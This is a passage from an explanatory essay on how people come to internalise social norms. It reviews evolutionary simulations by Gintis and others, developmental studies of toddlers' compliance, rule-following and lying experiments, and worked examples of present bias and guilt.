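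The system always stabilised within 100 rounds. The share of people who held a costly norm rose from 10% to more than 85%, and no group with a harmful norm survived. Groups without internalisation also disappeared quickly, unless more than 20% of people migrated in each round and dropped their altruism when they moved. The average g rose from 30% to at least 45%. The average a fell from 25% to 9%, because copying successful neighbours helped individuals but hurt their groups. More than 1,500 groups typically died out in a run of 100 rounds, yet Gintis found that ordinary population growth was enough to produce the altruists and eliminate the harmful norms; extinction accounted only for the changes in g and a.

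Two features of the set-up made these results easier to obtain. First, 26 people in every group of 100 carried the allele at the start, so the simulation did not test whether a rare allele could spread. Second, the norms had very large effects on groups. If everyone in a group held the best possible norm, each member's fitness rose by 1, to double the baseline. If everyone held the worst possible norm, fitness fell to zero. The personal loss of fitness was between 0.01 and 0.10. Almost any form of competition would remove a norm that leaves a whole group without children, so the results provide little evidence about norms that reduce a group's success by a few per cent.

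The 2011 simulation was more demanding. It had 1,000 groups of 36 people, and 95% of the population lacked the allele at the start, so a typical group contained fewer than two carriers. A group of altruists was only 5% fitter than a group without any. In each generation, a quarter of the people moved to a neighbouring group, and each group had a 10% chance of a conflict with a neighbour. The fitter group won, and the loser became a copy of it. Altruists also lost fitness by supporting the institutions that taught the norm and by resisting more rewarding behaviour. The 2003 simulation had no fitness loss from teaching, which helps to explain why g settled at over 45% there but at about 8% in 2011.

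After roughly 200 generations, about 57% of people held the costly norm. SIUE reports that the final share ranged from 50% to 75%, depending on the norm's cost. It also reports that a run could end with no altruists, though this never happened when at least 2% of people held the norm at the start. In groups this small, a few carriers can become common by chance, and the useful norm can then maintain itself. The allele may have crossed its threshold this way.

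These results make the argument more credible than the 2003 version did, but they assume that in each generation of prehistory, one group in ten fought a neighbour that could replace it entirely. If wars were rarer, or if the losers usually survived and kept their customs, war would do less to offset the disadvantage of following the norm and less to remove harmful norms.

### Letting people weigh the norm

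In all of these models, people who hold a norm obey it. Real people who value honesty may still lie if the price is right. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, review a family of "norm-utility" models, in which obeying a norm is one of several things that people value. An early example comes from the economist George Akerlof. In the review's notation, a person chooses whether to obey (x = 1) or not (x = 0) so as to maximise

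U(x) = A₀π(x) − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ.

Here π is the material payoff, y is 1 if the person believes in the norm and 0 otherwise, and ȳ is the share of other people who support it. The A₁ term is the discomfort of acting against one's own belief, and it is the only term that represents internalisation. The A₂ term is the reputation lost among people who support the norm. Someone with a large A₂ and no belief in the norm is an instrumental complier. Gavrilets and colleagues point out that norm-utility models usually treat personal norms as fixed, so they describe how people behave once they have internalised a norm but don't explain how they came to internalise it.

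Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson let the capacity itself evolve in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017). In its simplest form, their utility function is

U(x) = (1 − η)π(x) + ηvx,

where x is 1 if the person joins in a collective task, v is the value that the group's norm places on joining in, and η (eta) is an inherited trait between 0 and 1. A person with η = 0 is "undersocialised" and looks only at the payoff. A person with η = 1 is "oversocialised" and ignores the payoff altogether. People can also punish free riders, and the group can promote a norm of doing so. Norms hardly matter to anyone at the start. Selection then acts on the payoffs people actually receive and on the success of their groups, whatever satisfaction they take in obeying.

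In the simulations, internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily, and changed behaviour much more, when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting participation alone was not effective. Most people ended up with an intermediate level of internalisation (η), but some runs also produced small minorities of oversocialised people, who would make extreme sacrifices whatever the material loss, and of undersocialised people, who were unaffected by norms.

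The utility function suggests one reason for the difference. If joining in or punishing leaves a person worse off by k overall, the person does it only when ηv is greater than (1 − η)k, or η exceeds k/(k + v). Suppose v is 1. If the loss from joining in is 0.5, nobody with an η below one third will join in, so while η is small there is no helpful behaviour for selection to favour. If the loss from punishing is only 0.05, an η just under 0.05 is enough. A slight susceptibility to norms can therefore produce some punishers, and other people will then cooperate simply to avoid punishment.

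Gintis made a related calculation in 2003. Suppose cooperating reduces a person's fitness by s*, a fraction P of the group is willing to punish, and a fraction Q shirks anyway. To make shirking unprofitable, the punishers must together inflict a loss of s* on each shirker. If punishers lose as much fitness as they inflict, each punisher loses Qs*/P. With s* = 0.2, P = 0.8 and Q = 0.05, this comes to 0.0125. When g is 0.083, a norm of always cooperating would reduce fitness too much to survive, while a norm of punishing shirkers would survive easily. But if only 2% of people punish and the other 98% shirk, each punisher would lose 9.8, nearly ten times a normal person's fitness. Punishment is therefore also much harder to start than to maintain, at least for punishers who try to deter everyone.

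Large differences in rank can stop norm internalisation from evolving. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, used the same utility function in groups of eight whose members fight over the proceeds of their joint work. The higher-ranked fighter wins 90% of the time, takes the loser's share and rises further in rank. People of low rank discount the payoff from joint work because they expect to lose it. When nothing limited differences in rank, about half the population cooperated while the other half lived off them, and hardly anyone internalised the norm. Those who might have gained from internalising it were at the bottom and almost never had children. When the model capped the differences, people moved up and down more, internalisation evolved to a significant degree, and large fractions of the population cooperated.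 Weighing up payoffs and internalising a norm each carried a cost of 0.1, so neither had a built-in advantage, and the contrast came from who was able to reproduce.

### Does it help to copy the majority?

Psychologists distinguish between injunctive norms, which are what a group says is right, and descriptive norms, which are what most of its members do. In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa (2024) simulated people who inherit two separate traits, one for how much they value following injunctive norms and one for how much they value following descriptive norms. The population had 500 groups of 16 people, who went through 40 rounds of collective action in a lifetime. They tried 121 combinations of the values that the injunctive norm placed on cooperating and punishing, and ran each one 25 times, for 30,000 generations each time.

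With injunctive norms alone, promoting punishment again worked better than promoting cooperation, and valuing cooperation too highly could backfire. When the norm gave cooperation the maximum value of 1 and punishment a value of 0.5, only about 3% of people cooperated. When it gave both a value of 0.5, cooperation evolved reliably. This is probably because free riders exploit people who internalise a strong norm of cooperating, who then leave few descendants, whereas people who internalise a norm of punishing remove the benefit of free riding.

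When conformity started near zero, it did not evolve, and adding it to the model changed almost nothing. The researchers then assumed that people already had a moderate tendency to conform, which had evolved because copying the majority is a good way to learn about food or danger. ("Exapted" in the title means that a trait evolved for one purpose and then served another.) When average conformity started at 0.3, cooperation evolved over a much wider range of conditions. About 60% of people cooperated even when the injunctive norm gave no value to either cooperating or punishing. The combination that had previously produced 3% cooperation now produced more than 70%.

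In a typical run with that combination, the population cooperated out of conformity for the first few hundred generations, with very few punishers. Cooperation then fell to around 50% between the 1,000th and the 2,000th generation, while groups with many punishers began to appear. After that, the inherited susceptibility to injunctive norms rose steeply, punishment spread, and conformity almost disappeared. Conformity had kept groups different for long enough that competition between them could favour punishers. The population ended up with a mix of vigilantes, who were strongly attached to the punishing norm, and selfish people, who cooperated to avoid punishment.

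This model also addresses the doubts about group selection. In a run without the head start in conformity, half of each group moved away in every generation, yet the groups came to differ greatly in cooperation while staying genetically similar, as Gintis's argument requires.

Two assumptions limit what follows from Kido and Takezawa's model. They fixed the injunctive norm in advance and allowed it to favour only helpful behaviour, so their groups could not teach anything harmful. They also started each generation with random behaviour. When children copied their parents instead, conformity became an obstacle, because once free riding was established everyone conformed to it. Such copying from parents, or vertical transmission, is the main way norms spread in the models of Bowles and Gintis, so conformity may not help norms pass the threshold in those models.

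### A useful minority

Odouard and colleagues asked whether internalisers could evolve without any outside benefit, such as the cleanliness norm that pays for the capacity in Gintis's model. They also made punishment imperfect. Each person has a certain chance of being seen, which varies from round to round, and anyone seen free riding gets no share of the group's proceeds. A person cooperates if

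q · B ≥ (1 − h) · c,

where q is the chance of being seen, B is the share that each person received last time, c is the cost of cooperating and h is the person's current commitment to it. Suppose B is 2, c is 1 and the chance of being seen is 30%. Someone with h = 0 compares an expected loss of 0.6 with a cost of 1 and free rides. Someone with h = 0.5 compares 0.6 with 0.5 and cooperates. At h = 1 a person cooperates even in complete secrecy.

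Internalisers are people whose h moves towards 1 while most of their group cooperates and towards 0 while most of it doesn't. They started as 2% of the population and competed with people who adjusted h selfishly and people who never adjusted it. For comparison, the researchers ran the same simulations with unconditional cooperators in place of the internalisers. They ran both versions in two quite different models, one with direct conflict between groups of fixed size and another in which groups spread across a landscape and competed for food.

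Internalisers never became a majority. Their average share ranged from almost zero to about a third, and they made the most difference when they were only about 10% of the population. When cooperating produced roughly three to three and a half times its cost, the middle range of benefits, their presence usually at least doubled cooperation above the level that error alone would produce. Most of the increase came from people who were not internalisers. Groups with many internalisers cooperated either a great deal or hardly at all, and competition could then favour the cooperative groups. In the landscape model, internalisers also tended to start the recoveries after long periods without cooperation. Slumps longer than 3,000 rounds made up only 3% of the time populations spent in slumps when internalisers were present, compared with 33% when they were absent.

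The model shows that group competition and imperfect punishment can sustain internalisers even when they have no other advantage. But the capacity to internalise norms is widespread among humans, whereas internalisers stay rare in the model because they bear the burden of cooperation that benefits others. As cooperation becomes more rewarding, they do more than their share and become even rarer. If the capacity is close to universal in humans, it probably needed either a benefit to the individual of the kind Gintis assumes or a more effective form of punishment than this model allows.

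### When people copy each other's preferences

All the later models so far treat susceptibility to norms as something people inherit and keep for life. Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, let people acquire it from one another. Two people face a shared problem, such as a snowdrift that blocks both their driveways. Each decides whether to help clear it and also states a belief about whether one ought to. A person's utility is

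U = (1 − ψ)M + ψ[(1 − τ)C + τN].

M is the material payoff. C is 1 if a person's stated belief matches their own action, and N is 1 if it matches the other person's belief or, in another version, the other person's action. The weight ψ (psi) measures how much norms matter compared with material payoffs, and τ (tau) measures how much agreeing with others matters compared with acting on one's own stated belief.

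With fixed weights and payoffs, the population can settle in either of two states. Suppose clearing the drift is worth 1/2 to each person and takes effort worth 1/3 in total. If norms had no weight, people would help half the time. With ψ at 0.2 and τ at 0.5, they help 87.5% of the time if everyone professes that one should help, and 12.5% of the time if everyone professes that one shouldn't.

When people in the model imitated the weights of anyone with higher utility, as well as their actions and beliefs, more stable outcomes were possible. A population of similar people could split into two lasting groups that differed in how much they cooperated, what they professed and how much they cared about agreeing with others. When cooperating meant giving up more, people could act more closely in line with widely held beliefs while the society also divided.

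This model has no genes or births, so it cannot explain where the capacity to internalise came from. It covers what happens once people have that capacity and can pick up goals from their peers. They copy whoever has the highest utility, which includes the satisfaction of living up to a norm. In the simulations, perfect satisfaction was worth 1 and the largest possible material payoff was worth 1/2. Someone satisfied with living up to a norm could therefore attract more imitators than a richer person who didn't hold it, regardless of which of them would have had more children.

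## How does a social rule become a person's own motive, and how can one tell that it has?

In Bowles and Gintis's model, a carrier child with one norm-holding parent learns the norm with probability b, which summarises the effect of years of scolding, praise and example. Reducing this process to one number obscures how hard it is to tell whether a child has adopted a rule or has only learnt how to stay out of trouble, since the child behaves much the same in either case while a parent is in the room.

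### Willing and grudging obedience

In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) distinguished two kinds of compliance among 108 children in Iowa, whom they observed with their mothers at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Each mother asked her child to do the tedious job of tidying away a great many toys, and forbade the child to touch attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach. Observers classified the child's behaviour in each half-minute. In "committed compliance" the child adopted the mother's aim, moving from one pile of toys to the next without prompting, or looking at the shelf, saying "no touch" and turning away. In "situational compliance" the child cooperated half-heartedly and drifted back to playing, or to the shelf, when the mother stopped intervening.

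Children accepted prohibitions much earlier than chores. At 45 months, they showed committed compliance in 85% of the 30-second intervals in which they paid attention to the forbidden toys, but in only 29% of the intervals in the tidying task.

The researchers then watched what the children did without their mothers. Each child spent eight minutes with the shelf while the mother sat in the next room. During that time, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys and left. At the two older ages, the children also had five minutes to finish the tidying alone. Those who had shown more committed compliance with their mothers generally followed the rules better when alone. Twelve of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, and the largest was 0.43. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlations with following the rules when alone, and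 two significant negative ones. How willingly a toddler obeys therefore predicts what the child will do alone better than whether the child obeys.

It is still only a rough guide, since even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the differences between children. Temperament may also explain part of the link, because a naturally restrained child could have complied both with the mother and without her. Fearful children and those who were good at suppressing impulses showed more committed compliance with prohibitions, and the main analyses controlled for how forceful the mother was but not for the child's temperament. A two-year-old whose mother is behind a door may also well expect her back at any moment, so complying in her absence may not show that the child has internalised the rule.

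The children also seemed to take on the two kinds of rule separately, rather than acquiring a general conscience. Willingness to leave the shelf alone was almost unrelated to willingness to tidy up, and each mainly predicted the same behaviour when the child was alone. Compliance is more consistent across adults. Feldman, in *Toddlers' self-regulated compliance to mothers, caregivers, and fathers*, observed 90 toddlers and found that those who complied more with one adult tended to comply more with the others.

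Grudging obedience may be an early stage of internalising a rule rather than a failure to do so. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, using data on 1,364 children, describes a progression from situational (grudging) to committed (willing) compliance. In *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, Kochanska proposed that children who obey willingly come to see themselves as good, and that this "moral self" then leads them to behave well when alone. When she tested the idea on 74 children aged 56 months, it held for prohibitions and only for boys.

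### Understanding the message and accepting it

Psychologists used to ask which kind of discipline works best, often contrasting reasoning with the use of force. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, argued that with any method, children internalise a value only if they perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. They are more likely to accept it if they think the parent's reaction was appropriate, want to agree with the parent, and feel that the value was partly their own idea.

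Suppose a father sends his son to his room for taking his sister's bicycle without asking. The boy may miss the message and conclude that he was too noisy, or that his father prefers his sister. Or he may understand that he should have asked, but decide that the punishment was so unfair that he owes his father nothing. A patient explanation can fail because it is too complicated for the child to understand, and a shout can fail because the child understands the message but rejects it.

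The theory assumes that children do a good deal of reasoning. In the commentary *Beyond Cognition* (1994), Kochanska suggested that the theory best fits middle childhood and adolescence, and that research on younger children should look at more basic processes, such as their emotional reactions to having done wrong.

*Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* (Herbert, Kim and Kochanska, 2025) reports two studies of families in the American Midwest that give some support to the acceptance step. In the first, with 102 families, researchers measured how forcefully parents controlled their children at age four and a half. At eight, the children said how much they trusted and could rely on each parent. At ten and twelve, the researchers assessed whether the children endorsed adult values, how kind and helpful they were, and how they responded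 to their parents. Forceful control was associated with worse results only among children who viewed that parent less positively. The second study, of 200 families, found the same pattern for mothers but not for fathers.

The same order may therefore lead one child to adopt a value and another to become resentful. But the researchers did not assign parents to be strict or gentle, and in the first study the children described their parents more than three years after the researchers observed the discipline. The parents' behaviour in the meantime could have shaped both the children's opinions of them and the children's values.

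Outward obedience also tends to make a rule look more accepted than it is. *Flirting with resistance* describes research in which most of the children interviewed in middle childhood said they routinely complied while privately rejecting the parent's message or resenting having no choice. Some broke rules when no parent was there to disapprove, and the researchers suggest they were pursuing their own aims rather than defying anyone.

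### Is guilt enough?

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which arranges people's reasons for following a rule on a scale from outside pressure to full agreement. A girl's reason for visiting her grandmother every Sunday could fall anywhere on this scale.

| Kind of regulation | Why the girl visits |
|---|---|
| External | She would otherwise lose her pocket money |
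| Introjected | She would feel like a bad granddaughter if she stayed at home |
| Identified | She thinks it matters that old people have company |
| Integrated | Looking after her family is part of the person she wants to be |

*Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, an essay on a Chinese text that teaches children how to behave, describes introjection as surveillance that "has moved inward". The child obeys even when no adult is present, to avoid feeling ashamed, guilty or unworthy.

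This theory treats introjection as incomplete internalisation. Gintis would count it as internalisation, because he defines an internal norm by sanctions such as shame and guilt. The distinction matters little to the grandmother, who gets her visit either way, but it matters more to the girl. In 2021 Joshua Howard and colleagues published a meta-analysis of students' motives for studying, covering 344 samples and more than 220,000 people. Identified reasons were particularly strongly associated with persistence. Introjected reasons were also associated with persistence, but with signs of ill-being as well. Studying for rewards or to avoid punishment was associated with lower well-being and no greater persistence.

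These are correlations, and students who are already happy and successful may find it easier to value their studies. If guilt does lower well-being, though, a community can get reliable behaviour from its members while leaving them somewhat worse off, and nobody watching from outside would notice. Self-determination theorists think parents can help children past the halfway stage. *A Conceptual Analysis of Food Parenting Practices* reports that they recommend warm involvement, clear structure and support for the child's autonomy, because these satisfy needs for closeness, competence and choice.

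### The forbidden robot

If people accept a value more readily when it seems to be their own, then heavy pressure could be self-defeating. Jonathan Freedman tested this on schoolboys in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told each boy not to play with a very desirable toy robot, using either a severe or a mild threat, and then left him alone with it. Almost all the boys resisted. Several weeks later, with the threat removed, those who had resisted were again allowed to play with the robot. About two thirds of the severely threatened boys played with it, compared with about a third of the mildly threatened boys.

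The proposed explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A frightening threat gives a boy a clear reason for leaving the robot alone. If the threat was mild, he has given up something he wanted for no very good reason, and he can resolve the conflict by deciding that he didn't want it much or that playing with it would be wrong. That reason is his own, so it remains when the threat is gone. The textbook chapter *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* describes a similar experiment in which children rated a forbidden toy before and after the ban. Those who had received a mild threat liked it less afterwards.

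Recent work has weakened this explanation. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) coordinated a replication of a standard dissonance experiment in 19 countries, with almost 5,000 participants. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe the experiment in *Cognitive Dissonance*. Students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed. The researchers reminded some of them that they were free to refuse, and told the rest to write. According to the theory, the students who felt free should have changed their minds more, because they couldn't blame anyone else for what they had written. But both groups moved about one point on a nine-point scale towards the position they had argued for, with a negligible difference between them.

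Students who argued against their own opinions changed their attitudes more than those who wrote about a neutral subject. The first group also reported more discomfort and much more inner conflict. Critics replied that students who felt freer had changed their minds more, whichever group they were in. In *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), the replicators answered their critics and reported that underpowered studies were common in the earlier literature.

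Writing essays about tuition fees is very different from being a boy left alone with a robot, so the replication doesn't refute Freedman. But it is hard to reconcile with Kelman's study of seventh-graders, whose opinions changed more when they wrote their essays under less pressure. Acting in line with a rule can probably bring people's attitudes closer to it, but it is much less certain than textbooks have suggested that gentle pressure does this better than heavy pressure.

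### Approval that outlasts the caregiver

A different account of the mechanism starts from ordinary learning by reward. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How we learn social norms*, the process has three stages. Newcomers to a situation first look for clues about what people do there. They then form a prediction of what others will approve of, act on it, and correct it when they meet with a smile or a frown. Finally they add the norm to those they already hold. A common way to write the correction is

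new expectation = old expectation + α · (feedback − old expectation),

where α is the speed of learning. Suppose α is 0.3, approval counts as 1 and no response counts as 0. A child who expects nothing at first, and whose mother praises him five times for sharing, ends up with an expectation of 0.83. If he then shares five times without any response, the expectation falls to 0.14. Learning of this kind adapts quickly, but it doesn't explain a conscience, because a child who learnt only in this way would stop sharing soon after people stopped noticing.

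Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a solution in *Value Internalization* (2024), using simulated learners as a model of human development. While the caregiver is present, the learner uses her reactions to train an internal model of her approval. When she is absent, this model supplies the reward, so the learner no longer treats her silence as zero reward. Learners with the model kept up what they had been taught and extended it to unfamiliar tasks, whereas learners without it gradually unlearned their socialised behaviour. When training was incomplete, a learner could earn reward from its internal model in ways the caregiver would not have approved of. Similarly, a boy who has learnt to feel proud of a clear floor might push his toys under the bed. The simulations show that such a mechanism would work, but they do not show that children have one.

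Some brain-scan evidence suggests that a moral rule can change how rewarding a gain is. In *Moral transgressions corrupt neural representations of value* (2017), Molly Crockett and colleagues had people choose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks went to the person choosing in some rounds and to a stranger in others. Most people required more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. The dorsal striatum, part of a network that responds to reward, responded less to money earned by shocking the stranger than to money people earned by shocking themselves, particularly in those more reluctant to harm the stranger. Activity in a region at the side of the prefrontal cortex tracked how blameworthy a choice was.

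This could affect whether the seller of the cracked cart lies. If shame feels like losing 40 coins, the seller will still lie for 200, but if dishonest coins are worth nothing to the seller, no sum will be enough. The scans are more consistent with some discounting of the money itself, but they don't show that a rule causes it. Sympathy for the stranger or the thought of what other people would say could also reduce the pleasure of the money.

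Fear and shame may help people learn norms as well as keep them. Kochanska and colleagues cite research suggesting that psychopaths respond poorly to punishment partly because they feel too little fear, which would make it harder for them to learn to suppress forbidden acts. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which psychopathic people's brains gave a weaker error signal when they watched others act, and suggest that such people may learn less about norms this way.

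### A pointless rule

Researchers can test for internalisation in Gintis's sense by removing every outside reason for keeping a rule and counting how many people still keep it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025, *Why people follow rules*) did this in experiments with 14,034 people, most of them Americans recruited online.

Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth one dollar, and lost a unit every second. The instructions stated that they would earn most by finishing as fast as possible and that they could set off again whenever they liked. The instructions also included a rule to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Nobody punished those who broke the rule, nobody else gained or lost by it, and the researchers could not identify the participants.

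Seventy percent of participants who went straight to the task waited, compared with 58% of those who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting or not waiting. On average, participants gave up 48% of what they could have earned, more than the 28% that people typically give away when dividing money with a stranger.

People can care about what others would do or think even when they are alone at a screen. To separate this from respect for the rule itself, Gächter and colleagues asked other participants what they would do depending on how many other people waited. 29% chose to wait when at most a fifth of other people did, compared with 56% when more than four fifths did. The results were similar when the situations varied in how many people disapproved of jumping the light. Combining these answers with those from a later experiment, the researchers estimate that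 about 23% of people follow the rule whatever others do or think.

Real examples had similar effects. In one experiment, participants could see the circles of up to six earlier players. About 77% waited when they saw nobody else, but only 55% did when they saw six players all jump the light. Seeing others wait did little to raise the share who waited. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, again found that seeing people break a rule leads others to break it.

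The last experiment added ordinary reasons for obeying, one at a time. At first, participants who jumped the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. In later versions, they also faced a 10% or a 90% risk of losing all their earnings.

| Condition | Waited | Would wait whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| No outside reason | 55% | 27% |
| Charity loses a dollar | 61% | 39% |
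| Charity, plus 10% risk of punishment | 62% | 41% |
| Charity, plus 90% risk of punishment | 78% | 57% |

Only the first row measures respect for the rule alone. In the last row, waiting also earned the most money, so people who cared only about money would have waited too. In the middle column, more than half of the participants waited without any outside reason to, and all the added reasons together raised that share by only 23 percentage points.

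### Other reasons for waiting

Some participants may have waited because they misunderstood the task. The questions about earnings reduced obedience, so some of those who waited had probably not realised that waiting reduced their earnings. But confusion should wear off with practice, and waiting did not become less common. Among participants who answered the questions and then did the task three times alone, 50% waited the first time, 63% the second and 59% the third.

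Habit is a more serious possibility, since people stop at red lights every day without thinking. The researchers therefore made a version with no traffic light, in which the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared. Almost 60% waited, about the same as before. A habit of stopping at red lights can't explain that, although a general habit of following instructions could. People prone to shame were more likely to wait, which fits the idea that breaking even a pointless rule feels bad. Patient people were also more likely to wait, perhaps because the task consisted of waiting.

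Some participants might have suspected that someone was watching, or that the researchers would refuse to pay them. If such fears mattered much, more people should obey when the researchers know who they are. At a laboratory in Nottingham where the researchers knew this, 60% of 103 students waited. Students differ from online workers in other ways, but this result doesn't suggest that being identifiable made much difference.

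The wish to please the experimenter is the hardest explanation to exclude. Gächter and colleagues accept that their participants were responding to what an experimenter asked of them, but don't regard this as a flaw, because a rule is a demand that somebody has to state. That is reasonable in a study of why people obey rules, but less satisfactory as evidence that they have made a rule their own. The 23% who ignored what other participants did and thought may still have cared what the researchers wanted. In Kelman's terms, some of them could have been complying for approval, or identifying with the role of a good research subject.

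The participants also couldn't have internalised this particular rule, because they had learned it only a minute or two earlier. They came with a readiness to respect rules in general. That readiness could itself be an internalised norm, which parents and schools instil by insisting on hundreds of separate rules. We would also expect it if people had an evolved capacity to pick up norms quickly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

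Another rival explanation comes from social identity theory, which holds that people keep a norm to confirm their membership of a group. In its support, Kish Bar-On and Lamm cite anthropological evidence, collected by the sociologist Francesca Cancian, that people changed their norms very quickly once they joined groups with different ones. A norm that someone drops as soon as they change groups was probably never internalised, however faithfully they kept it before. This explanation seems weaker for the traffic-light task than for village life, because online workers who will never meet have little group membership to protect.

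### Lying in private

Experiments on lying avoid some of these problems because they concern a norm that people have known since childhood. Typically, each person rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the reports with what fair dice would produce. Gächter and colleagues cite a finding that people in such tasks forgo about 75% of what they could gain by cheating. Fear of detection can hardly explain this, since any single report could be true. Concern for reputation might, because somebody who reports the highest number may look like a liar even when telling the truth.

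In Gneezy's experiment, advisers could get more money by lying to a partner. They lied less when the partner would lose more, so concern for the partner may explain some of what looks like honesty. To separate the two motives, Gneezy had other students choose directly between the same divisions of money. Many more people chose the larger share for themselves when they didn't have to lie to get it.

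| Gain to the chooser, loss to the partner | Took the money when no lie was needed | Lied to get it | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 66% | 36% | 55% |
| 1, 10 | 42% | 17% | 40% |
| 10, 10 | 90% | 52% | 58% |

The gap between the two middle columns is good evidence that people dislike lying itself. Their partners lose the same amount either way and never learn what the alternative was, so neither kindness nor fear of discovery can explain the gap.

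The last column gives less support to the idea that people trade honesty off against money. Among those who would take the money if they could do so honestly, roughly half seem willing to lie for it, and the proportion is almost the same for a gain of 10 as for a gain of 1 when the partner loses an equal amount. The economists Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik pointed out in 2009 that Gneezy's results can't rule out a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome. On that account, the rate of lying changes with the stakes because people's concern for their partners changes, while their honesty stays fixed. The sums were small, however, and someone who refuses to lie for ten dollars might still lie for ten thousand, which few researchers can afford to test.

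## Can learned norms make people choose their long-run interest over a present desire?

In *A Cooperative Species*, Bowles and Gintis name impatience and weakness of will as failings that helpful norms correct. Gintis had already counted control of the emotions among the norms that raise fitness. The objection that nearly everybody wants health and food anyway doesn't apply to norms of this kind, because people can want the right thing and still not do it. A man who drinks too much may want to be sober next year and still need help to avoid drinking this evening.

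### Ten coins now or thirteen later

Economists call one common form of this failing present bias, or giving extra weight to whatever is available immediately. Suppose a woman values any reward she has to wait for at 0.7 of its full amount. On Monday a friend offers her a choice between 10 coins on Friday and 13 on Saturday. Both are in the future, so they count as 7 and 9.1, and she plans to wait for the 13. On Friday the 10 coins count in full while the 13 still count as 9.1, so she takes the 10, even though neither the offer nor what she knows about it has changed since Monday.

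Now suppose she grew up with a norm of thrift, and taking the early money makes her feel guilty. If the guilt is like immediately losing *g* coins, she compares 10 − *g* with 9.1 on Friday, and waits if *g* is above 0.9. If *g* is only 0.5, she still takes the 10 coins but enjoys them less, so she is worse off than if she felt no guilt.

More generally, let x be the reward available now, L the later reward and β (beta) the weight she gives to later rewards. She waits if

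βL > x − g.

On Monday she would have planned to wait whenever L was greater than x. Her choices match that plan for every L only if *g* equals (1 − β)x, which is 3 when x is 10. With a *g* of 5, she would wait for anything above 7.1 coins, so she would turn down 10 coins on Friday for 8 on Saturday. The right amount of guilt also increases with x, so a fixed amount is right for only one value of x.

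| Coins available now | Guilt that would match her plans | With guilt fixed at 3, she waits for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | Anything, or even nothing |
| 10 | 3 | More than 10 coins |
| 100 | 30 | More than about 139 coins |

This assumes that she feels the guilt immediately. If she feels it only the next day, she discounts it like everything else, so it has to be about 4.3 to have the same effect as immediate guilt of 3.

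Guilt in proportion to the temptation would solve the problem of size, and so would replacing the norm of thrift with a norm of keeping one's own resolutions. She would then feel guilty only when she broke a plan. She never planned to wait for 8 coins, so even strong guilt couldn't make her do so. But such a norm would also hold her to a plan that had become foolish, for example if she heard on Friday that her friend was about to leave town.

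### Is impatience a mistake?

If there is a 30% chance that the 13 coins will never arrive, they are worth 9.1 on average, and she is right to take the 10. Natural selection should favour steep discounting wherever the future is this doubtful. Someone whose risk of dying is 1% a year has a 90% chance of being alive in ten years to enjoy a reward. At 7% a year, the chance is only 48%, and a woman who put off having children for a decade might well have none. In *The behavioural constellation of deprivation* (2017), Gillian Pepper and Daniel Nettle argued on similar grounds that poor people often have good reason to attend to the present, because they have less control over what will happen to them later.

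A fixed risk during the wait doesn't make people change their minds. If the woman thinks something may go wrong between Friday and Saturday, she will prefer the 10 coins on Monday too. Doubt about the person making the offer is harder to tell apart from present bias. Suppose a stranger offers her 10 coins today or 13 next week, and she thinks there is a 30% chance he will never come back. The 13 coins are therefore worth 9.1 to her, so she takes the 10 today. If he offers her 10 next week or 13 the week after, both depend on his return, so she compares 7 with 9.1 and chooses the 13. A present-biased person who trusted him completely would make the same choices. They would differ only when he came back a week later, because the present-biased person would then take the 10, while the sceptic would have little reason to change her plan.

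Children seem to wait less for a reward when they have reason to doubt it will come. In *Rational Snacking* (2013), Celeste Kidd and colleagues had an adult promise 28 young children better art materials. The adult brought the materials to half of them and returned with an apology to the other half. The children could then eat one marshmallow straight away or wait up to 15 minutes for two. Those who had received the materials waited 12 minutes on average, and the others waited three.

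A norm of patience would harm a child whose elders usually break their promises. It is most useful where life has become safer and promises more reliable than they were when people's impatience evolved. That would be the kind of mismatch Gintis's argument depends on, though it is hard to know how much of anyone's impatience is left over from a more dangerous past and how much is a sensible response to the present. Whether an earlier plan should overrule a later desire is a separate, ethical question.

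### Values, habits, skills and trust

Nearly all the experiments on this subject measure how long people wait for a reward or how much of it they put off. A girl who used to eat her marshmallow at once and now waits to get two could have changed in several ways.

| What has changed | Why she now waits | What could undo the change |
|---|---|---|
| Her values | She admires waiting, or would be ashamed to grab | Coming to admire something else |
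| A habit | She always waits in this situation | An unfamiliar situation |
| A skill | She can picture the later treat, or distract herself from this one | Tiredness, or too strong a temptation |
| Her trust | She believes the second marshmallow will come | A broken promise |

Only a change of values amounts to internalising a norm, although a habit or a skill may serve her just as well.

### Following the green group

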